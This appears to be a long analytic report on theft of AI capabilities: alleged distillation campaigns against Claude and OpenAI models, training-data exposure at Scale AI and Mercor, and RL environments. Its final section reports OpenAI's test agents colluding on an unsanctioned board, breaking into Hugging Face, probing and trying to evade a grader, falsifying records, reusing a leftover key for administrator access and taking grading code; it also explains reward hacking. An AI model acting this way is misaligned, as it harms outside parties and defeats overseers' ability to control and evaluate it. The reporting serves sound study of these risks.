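A criminal group with few chips may prefer the small model even though it is less capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full use of a large model is worth $10 million a month and full use of a small one is worth $1 million. A group that could get 2 percent of the large model's value and 90 percent of the small one's would gain $200,000 a month from the large model and $900,000 from the small one. But many good small models are free, including those from Xiaomi and the K2 Team, so stealing one makes sense only if it can do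 something the free ones can't.

### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax wanted from Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its response. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence," based partly on technical records and, in some cases, on support from other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic competes with the three developers, and its claims remain allegations.

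MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered similar skills, plus data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had only a little over 150,000 exchanges, but its requests were unusual. It had Claude score answers against rubrics, using it as a grader for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, and asked for versions of politically sensitive answers that censors would accept.

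Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. This is the most direct evidence so far that demand follows capability, because the same company made a new choice as soon as a better target appeared. However, switching took almost no effort, and a thief who had spent months preparing to break into one system could not change targets in a day. More than half the traffic also stayed on older models, perhaps because they were cheaper or good enough for the task.

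Anthropic reported that Zhipu later tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards made the results less useful. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they thought had weaker safeguards. Zhipu sought capabilities it could extract, which were not always those of the strongest model.

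### The campaigns reported in September

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese developers and gives much larger numbers. The daily averages in the table are its totals divided by the number of days in each period, assuming "May to July" means three full months.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Reasoning data for Qwen models |
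| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Reasoning data, partly from its customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Reasoning data, partly from its customers' requests |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Cleaning reasoning data, grading and writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Training data from replayed user sessions |

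Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It alleged that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges. Either method would let a company distill Claude without making requests of its own.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. The customers supplied realistic prompts for free, but their secrets also went to Anthropic, including Chinese surveillance footage and working passwords for a Russian government database.

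The Alibaba figure overlaps with an earlier one, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, less than half the later average. The operators may have sped up, or Anthropic may have become better at recognizing their accounts.

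Other American developers have made similar accusations. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating together soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to draw out Gemini's reasoning.

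OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a campaign that began in the first week of July to extract model reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The operators got the models to reveal this reasoning, but OpenAI said the operators did not break into a database or reach stored conversations. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had found 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the activity on July 28.

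OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more for security reasons. OpenAI's count is not directly comparable with Anthropic's much larger count for Alibaba. OpenAI counted prompts that fitted one extraction pattern, whereas Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to each company.

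### Dates that don't fit in the government advisory

The US government had also been making accusations since the spring. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported on a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described coordinated campaigns to copy American models. In July, the government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

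The most detailed accusation came on September 8, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

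The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Models in the agencies' list | Released | Could they have helped train the original R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
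| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano," do not match any OpenAI product name. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. At least eight of the 12 models therefore came out too late to have contributed to the original R1 or V3. Three of those came out after mid-2025, when DeepSeek's supposed distillation of them ended.

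The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and released V3.2 that December. That would make most of the list possible, but the stated period is still wrong. The agencies may have had an accurate list of the models DeepSeek queried over a longer period but connected it to the wrong products.

This error matters because the agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading for leaving out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3. Only the GPT-4 family models on the list could have contributed to V3, so the other models listed are no evidence of what it really cost. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models in 2024, but the advisory's list is weak evidence that it did.

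Other entries have problems too. The agencies wrote that MiniMax distilled Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's alleged sources, although OpenAI released that model's weights for free under a license that lets anyone build on it.

They also said that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched that model on June 9, according to its June 2026 announcement, "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5," and the government was accusing Moonshot over K3 by July. That gap of about six weeks might be long enough for the last stages of training. But Anthropic's September report describes campaigns against its Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, which appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt. Moonshot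 could have bought Fable's answers from someone else, or the agencies may have had information that Anthropic didn't publish. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim about Fable is weaker than the broader claim that Moonshot distilled Claude.

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "core" of the companies' work. Scale is good evidence of how much the companies wanted the data but weak evidence of how much their models improved, because a company can collect 100 million responses and find most of them redundant.

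### China's reply and the argument over theft

China's commerce ministry responded on September 9. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations had no legal basis, that distillation was a normal and neutral technique, and that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In the longer Chinese statement, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (Xinhua, 2026), the spokesperson also accused some American developers of abusing their market position by imposing unfair geographic limits on users.

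The foreign ministry called the advisory a smear and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry did not address the allegations against particular companies. As far as Stan knew on September 10, the companies had not answered them either.

The charge of double standards has some basis. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. But the developers of those models published the weights for others to use, while Anthropic prohibits competitors from distilling its models and doesn't offer its service in China. The two practices therefore differ in whether the original developer allowed them, even where the technique is the same.

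Whether the Chinese companies committed theft depends on which conduct is at issue. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards and passwords, which Anthropic says is typical of these campaigns, is a crime regardless of how the accounts are used. It is hardest to argue that the answers themselves were stolen property. American copyright law protects human authorship, so it is a poor fit for text that a model wrote, and an answer sold to millions of customers is hard to defend as a trade secret.

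Hidden reasoning fits trade secret law better than visible answers do because the developer tries to keep it from customers. American law allows a company to study a product it bought honestly but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A developer could argue that a distiller used false identities to get reasoning the developer never offered for sale. No court appears to have ruled on any of these campaigns, so this argument is untested.

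In September 2025, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works. This history weakens any general complaint by Anthropic about learning from other people's work without paying, though it does not make fraudulent accounts lawful.

### How much distillation has helped Chinese models

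No one has published a numerical estimate of distillation's share of Chinese progress. Anthropic says that these companies' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it supports export controls on chips and wants to show that Chinese success does not prove them useless. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) more cautiously call distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and list it beside smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the everyday use of American models.

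*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy institute SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158.

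The agencies date the distillation campaigns from at least late 2024, near the end of the period in which the gap shrank most, and the gap widened during much of 2025. This is evidence against the strongest version of the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese progress, since we might then expect the gap to close fastest when distillation was most intense. Distillation could still have had a large effect. Chinese companies may have distilled models before anyone noticed, and the gap might have widened much more without the American data. SCSP warns that the index can't separate distillation from Chinese engineers' own improvements.

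A better test would train the same student model twice with the same computing power, once on outputs from American models and once on the best alternative data, and compare the results. The accused companies could run this test most easily, but they are also the least likely to publish the results. An American developer could approximate this test by distilling its own model into an open Chinese one. Anthropic says its distillation research found a significant improvement from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so publishing those results would help.

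### Defending a product that customers have to see

Limits on outgoing data that protect a weights file do almost nothing against distillation. If Alibaba's 151 million responses averaged 2,000 tokens of about four characters each (an assumption, since Anthropic gave no average), they came to about 1.2 terabytes of text, over half the size of the 2-terabyte model in the previous section's example. Sending that much text over three months takes only 1.2 megabits a second, well below the 10-megabit limit in that section. The text also goes out as ordinary answers to customers.

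Developers therefore have to decide which customers to trust. Anthropic looks for the organization behind a group of suspicious accounts, because banning accounts one by one achieves little. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic also runs programs that detect extraction attempts, and it can require users to prove their identity. It shares information with other developers and cloud companies, since a distiller who loses access to one model can turn to another. OpenAI banned accounts, strengthened its sign-up controls and fixed the flaw that exposed its models' reasoning.

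Another defense is to make each response less useful for training. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing all of it. *The Distillation Game* found that training a student model on summaries improved it less than training it on full reasoning, but still by a worthwhile amount. Training on answers alone generally helped less. A developer can hide more of the reasoning but still has to provide the answer the customer is paying for. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached a conclusion.

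The agencies recommended that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This could spoil a large dataset before the distiller noticed. An honest customer suspected by mistake could also get worse answers and might not find out. The tactic seems reasonable for accounts that a developer has already linked to a campaign, but risky for those that only send a lot of requests.

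### Why a model on sale is less worth stealing

A rival that can buy a model's answers has less reason to steal its weights. With ordinary access it can use the model, and through distillation it can keep part of the ability. If *d* is the share of the model's value that it can get in these ways, then theft adds only the rest, and the earlier formula becomes

**added gain = P × U × (1 − d) × V × T − C**

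Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival can spend $2 million on a 10 percent chance of stealing a model worth $10 million a month. The rival could capture half the model's value and would otherwise match it in six months. Without access to the outputs (*d* = 0), the expected gain is $3 million − $2 million = $1 million. If access and distillation already provide 60 percent of the value, theft adds only $1.2 million before costs, and the rival would lose $800,000 on average.

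Distillation is cheap by comparison. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers in the Alibaba estimate above would cost about $7.5 million, plus the charge for processing the prompts. That is more than the attempted break-in costs in this example, but the buyer is far more likely to get what it paid for and can stop buying when more data no longer helps.

The effect is weaker for other thieves. A criminal group can't distill a large model without a training cluster, and if it uses the model as a customer, the safeguards still apply. An intelligence service may not want to send its secrets to an American company. Chinese surveillance footage, for example, reached Anthropic through Moonshot. For these thieves, *d* may be close to zero even when the model is on sale.

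For an unreleased model, *d* is close to zero for everyone because there are no public outputs to collect. A rival that wants the model's abilities has to break in, recruit an insider or wait. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. The Discord group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April shows that access restrictions can fail, but it would be hard to collect millions of responses through a few borrowed logins without being noticed.

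The incentive then depends on how long the rival would have to wait. In the example above, each month of exclusive use adds $500,000 to the expected gain, so a $2 million theft pays only if the rival would otherwise wait more than four months. A model is hardly worth stealing if it goes on sale in a few weeks, but it becomes a much more attractive target if the developer keeps it private for a year, unless a competitor sells something similar in the meantime.

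Competitors may fill that gap sooner than the developer expects. Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos in hacking ability (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu had allegedly distilled the hacking skills of another American company's best model. It is unclear how much this contributed to GLM-5.3's ability, but Anthropic could not have prevented the distillation by keeping Mythos private.

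Better defenses against distillation also increase the incentive to steal the weights. If they cut *d* from 60 to 20 percent in the same example, the expected result of stealing the weights rises from a loss of $800,000 to a gain of $400,000. No company is publicly known to have turned to weight theft because its distillation failed. Zhipu instead moved to models with weaker safeguards, which will work only while some developer sells a comparable model with less protection.

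## Training data exposed at Scale AI and Mercor

A rival that sees the work a developer commissions from people can learn where the developer thinks its next model needs to improve, whereas distilling Claude lets it copy only what Claude already does. Much of the commissioned work goes through contractors such as Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit specialists and manage their projects. Scale left customers' documents open to anyone with the link, and hackers broke into Mercor in March 2026.

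### What developers buy from data contractors

Developers order expert-written answers, in which a doctor or lawyer writes the response the model should have given. They also order preference judgments, in which a contractor compares answers and picks the better one. Business Insider described a Mercor project for Meta that included such comparisons. Rubrics list what a good answer must contain and how many points each item earns. Project instructions cover what tasks contractors should write, which mistakes to look for and how to settle doubtful cases.

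Engineers usually train a scoring model on the preference judgments. It gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices:

**probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. A two-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 88 percent. A thief with enough judgments could train a similar scorer without paying anyone to compare answers, but that scorer would also reproduce the original customer's tastes and mistakes.

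Instructions and rubrics reveal much more about a developer's plans than scraped web text, which rivals can collect themselves. For example, a rubric for reviewing contracts might give two points for noticing who pays if a sale falls through and deduct three for applying the wrong state's law. A rival who read it would learn that the developer probably wants to sell to lawyers and that its current model confuses jurisdictions.

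Project instructions are also easier to use than most stolen know-how, because developers write them for strangers to follow. Liew's customers, by contrast, needed someone who had run DuPont's process.

### Scale's open documents and its suit against Mercor

In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale was using public Google Docs to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the reporters reviewed thousands of pages across 85 documents, including training data and at least seven confidential Google manuals. Some files were editable, so a stranger could have changed the instructions and spoiled the data that contractors produced.

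This is good evidence that the documents were exposed, but it doesn't show that a competitor read them. Scale would probably have had trouble finding out whether one had, because people can usually open a public Google Doc without signing in.

Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Large customers then moved sensitive work elsewhere, according to *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* by Sacra, an investor research firm. Sacra says that customers give Scale unreleased model outputs, scoring rubrics and product roadmaps. A developer that stayed would have been sending such material to a company nearly half owned by a competitor.

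On September 3, 2025, Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that some of the documents allegedly concerned one large customer and that Ling allegedly shared them with Mercor. Scale said the documents "amount to a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale," as quoted in Eslinger's *AI Co. Sues Rival, Ex-Exec Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2025).

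Mercor co-founder Surya Midha said the company had hired many people from Scale and was investigating, according to Claims Journal (2025). If Scale's allegations are true, Ling took plans for winning business rather than training data. Those plans would still contain information about training data, because a plan for serving an AI developer has to describe what the developer wants to buy.

### The break-in at Mercor

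The attack on Mercor came through LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. LiteLLM said in its *Security Update* (2026) that the attackers had probably gained access through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran on its own code. On March 24, 2026, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. The code searched users' machines for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

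TechInformed puts LiteLLM's downloads at nearly 95 million a month, or about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older, safe versions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected and that the attack has been linked to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The attackers therefore probably did not choose Mercor for its training data.

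Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have the files. It is unclear how the gang got them, but Nolan cites researchers at the security firm Wiz who think TeamPCP had begun working with it.

The table separates what Mercor confirmed from what others claimed. The hackers' figures come from SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and Mercor's position comes from its June 25 update (Mercor, 2026).

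| Material | Unconfirmed claims | Mercor's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 4 terabytes | No figure |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Not mentioned |
| Contractors' data | A 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents | Sensitive data of "only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Customers' information | Datasets and details of secret projects, according to unconfirmed online reports | "Very limited" impact, because many customers use their own platforms |

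The Next Web presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding, but Mercor's update and breach notice give no total. The figure is physically possible, since downloading that much in seven days requires an average of 53 megabits a second, which an ordinary business connection can handle.

The source code, user database and videos add up to the claimed total of four terabytes, so Lapsus$ may not have had any large customer datasets. It could still have had instructions and rubrics, which take up almost no space. Ding's 14,000 pages, stored as plain text, would take up about a hundred-thousandth of the total. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal tickets, according to Nolan, and Mercor's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, according to TechInformed. No one has publicly confirmed that the stolen messages contained a customer's instructions.

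Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). They allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the suits. If the screenshots did leak, some could show a customer's project, so the personal data may be hard to separate from training secrets.

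### How Mercor's customers reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal in April. Meta later said it had ended the work as part of a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The Next Web reported in early April that OpenAI was investigating but had not paused its projects. Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal.

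Mercor claimed in its June update that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us." That conflicts with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July. By then Mercor was in early talks to raise money at twice its October 2025 valuation of $10 billion.

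Meta's reaction suggests that it took the risk to its secrets seriously, though it may also have worried about lawsuits or its reputation. Meta could drop Mercor more easily than its competitors could because it owned nearly half of Scale. Dropping Mercor might have made OpenAI or Google rely more on Scale, so their decision to stay is weak evidence that they lost nothing important.

### What an extortionist and a rival would each want

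Identity documents and interview videos are useful to an extortion gang because releasing them brings lawsuits against the company and angers its contractors. If the company refuses to pay, the gang can sell the files to fraudsters.

An attack on shared software also spreads the cost over many victims. In a hypothetical campaign that costs $500,000 and reaches 1,000 companies, the attackers spend $500 per company. If one company in 100 pays $100,000, they collect $1 million. A contractor can lose its customers' training secrets in such a campaign even if the attackers know nothing about AI training materials such as rubrics. TeamPCP has said publicly that it intends to work with extortion groups on such campaigns, according to a Cybernews report that Nolan cites.

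A rival developer would want the few megabytes of instructions and rubrics but have little use for passport scans. According to The Next Web, Lapsus$ began auctioning the Mercor data on criminal forums, so a developer might not have to break in. A buyer would have to trust criminals about what the files contained and could face prosecution later. No developer is publicly known to have bought the data.

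In the clearest reported use of the data, it helped the Discord group find Claude Mythos Preview in April. That use fits neither motive, and it shows that even "very limited" customer information can help someone get into a developer's systems.

### How better models change the value of human work

Stealing a dataset saves a rival, at most, what it would cost to make an equally useful one. That cost has fallen sharply for simple material because models can write it, as they did for the K2 Team. In most cases, there is now little reason to pay people for ordinary summaries or basic programming answers, or to steal datasets of them.

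Better models can lower or raise the value of stolen expert answers, depending on what experts charge for the ones the models can't write. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival could steal 10,000 answers that would cost $200 each to commission, or $2 million in total. Now suppose a better model can write 8,000 of them for $1 each. If experts still charge $200 for each of the other 2,000, stealing all 10,000 saves $408,000. If those 2,000 need rare specialists who charge $1,500 an answer, it saves about $3 million.

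Some evidence suggests that demand for expert work is growing. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, according to The Next Web. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had drafted elite engineers to label data. Neither fact measures what a stolen dataset would be worth. Revenue can rise because customers buy more work at the same price, and Meta may have used its own engineers partly to keep the work away from contractors.

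Knowing which 2,000 questions to ask may be worth more than the answers. A developer finds these questions by testing its model, studying the failures and deciding which matter to customers. The Next Web similarly argues that competitors can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. A thief who learns the selection method can apply it to the next model, but the answers lose their value once models can write them.

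But a rival's model will fail on different questions, which a competent rival can find through its own testing. As with xAI's code, the instructions would therefore be worth more to a developer further behind, whose model probably still has many of the weaknesses that the leader has paid to fix. Developers may have reason to protect old project instructions even after they no longer need them.

### One contractor with several developers' plans

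Mercor worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Scale's open documents covered three competing developers. A thief who breaks into such a contractor may get several companies' plans in one attack. The plans are also worth more together because the thief can compare them. A weakness that four developers are paying to fix is probably hard to fix, and a project that only one has ordered may point to an idea the others have missed.

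Using more contractors doesn't reduce the expected loss from breaches. If each has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a year, a developer that divides its work equally among four has an 18.5 percent chance of at least one breach. Each breach would expose only a quarter of the work, so the expected loss is still 5 percent of the work. The developer is less likely to lose everything at once, but it has to check four companies' security instead of one.

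Mercor's explanation for the limited damage suggests a more useful precaution. A developer can keep its projects on its own platform, show contractors only the tasks they need and log what they open. A hacker inside the contractor's network would then find much less, though thousands of people may still have to read the instructions, and any of them can photograph a screen.

Files can also remain with a contractor after the work ends. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the data-labeling company Sama is winding down and selling its assets. Developers should make sure a departing or failing contractor deletes its copies before creditors or a new owner take control of them.

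A company that collects training data in-house avoids relying on a contractor but has a new collection of data to protect. In April 2026, Meta began recording its employees' computer activity in detail to train its models. It paused the program in June after the data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

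## RL environments and graders sought by OpenAI's own agents

Mercor and other data contractors now sell RL environments as well as expert-written answers. A written answer shows a model one good response, but an environment's grader can score any number of attempts, including approaches its builders didn't think of.

### How an environment trains a model

A coding task's prompt might ask a model to fix a calendar program that miscounts the days between two dates when February 29 falls between them. The environment is a copy of the program's code on an isolated machine, with tools to edit and run it. The grader runs 12 tests that the model can't see. Ten check features that already work, and two check the leap-year cases that fail. An attempt scores 1 if it passes all 12 tests and 0 otherwise.

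| What the model did | Attempts | Score | Score minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the leap-year rule | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Copied the correction from a later version of the code, left in the project's history | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Fixed only the dates in the bug report | 4 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Fixed the bug but broke another feature | 2 | 0 | −0.25 |

A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the average for the same task, here 0.25. It makes the steps in the two passing attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. The copied correction gets the same score as the real one, so the model also learns to search for leftover answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Barber and Denain, who drew on interviews with 18 people for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, found that buyers and builders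 cared most about preventing it. One builder told them that prevention takes "many many iterations."

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of at least one success in eight attempts (1 − 0.98⁸) and a 73 percent chance in 64. Several of the people interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent, so even a good task becomes less useful as the model improves.

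### What environments cost and who sells them

The prices below come from Barber and Denain, who took the figure for an ordinary website from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Replica of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
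| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Contracts for RL environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to develop ChatGPT Agent, and developers can reuse such replicas for later models. A replica should stay useful longer than any single task, since its owner can keep writing harder tasks for it.

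Sellers of RL environments include specialist startups and older data contractors such as Surge and Turing. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that one startup, Mechanize, was working with Anthropic and offering engineers up to $500,000 a year. Another, Prime Intellect, runs an open hub where smaller developers can get environments. AI developers also build their own, partly to avoid a contractor's markup and partly to hide what they are training their models to do.

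Environments gain value as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, because a faulty task wastes the compute spent on it. Mechanize puts that compute cost at about $2,400 per task. If 20 percent of a developer's tasks had faulty graders and taught the model nothing, better checking that halved this share would save $240,000 of compute for every 1,000 tasks. The developer could therefore pay up to $240 more per task for better-checked tasks. If compute spending per task grew tenfold, that premium could reach $2,400, which is above the usual price of a whole task today.

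AI agents can lower prices by writing tasks cheaply, though probably by less for well-tested tasks. Barber and Denain's sources said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks drawn from real flaws in popular software. An agent passes by exploiting a particular flaw to retrieve a "flag," a piece of data that proves it got in. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

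OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 700 of those 1,200 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into its systems using login credentials that users had exposed online and unreported software flaws.

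Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. For some tasks, the flaw can't be exploited.

Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to any task. They kept going because, according to the benchmark's paper, a correct flag was not enough. They concluded that the grader would also check the record of their work for use of the intended flaw, and they spent days looking for a way around that check.

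Some agents set up automatic messages to report on the grader after they submitted their work. They recruited other agents to end their own runs and trigger the messages. Others tried to swap the target programs for easier ones or falsify their own records. The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how the grader worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so the flags alone would have been enough to pass. OpenAI wrote that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score." Their mistake was reasonable, because the benchmark's published code does penalize flags obtained in unintended ways, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

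OpenAI first said, on July 21, that the models broke in "to obtain test solutions" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding the grader. Their explanation fits the agents' behavior better, since most of the agents already had their answers. Greenblatt notes that some agents also sought solutions to particular tasks, or credentials to share with the others.

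The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the main model. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these agents mostly ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI could also redact what the researchers published, although they wrote that they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. These limits leave more doubt about how often each motive occurred than about whether agents were trying to learn about the grader.

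On July 19, agents took grading material from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents running on a different internal model found a digital key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. According to a fuller company account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, five agents, continuing work others had begun, ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, altered evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

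### How an agent differs from other thieves

An agent can use grading code to raise its score without moving the code anywhere, whereas Ding had to get Google's files out of the company before he could profit from them. Software that watches for files leaving the network, like the program that exposed Li's alleged copying, could therefore miss this kind of theft.

The agents also had less to lose than an employee who steals, since they risked mainly a failed task rather than a career and possibly prison. Those that had already seen a flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to disqualify them. Other agents recruited some of them for risky experiments, reasoning that their scores were already lost. The cost term in the formula for expected gain was therefore close to zero for these agents.

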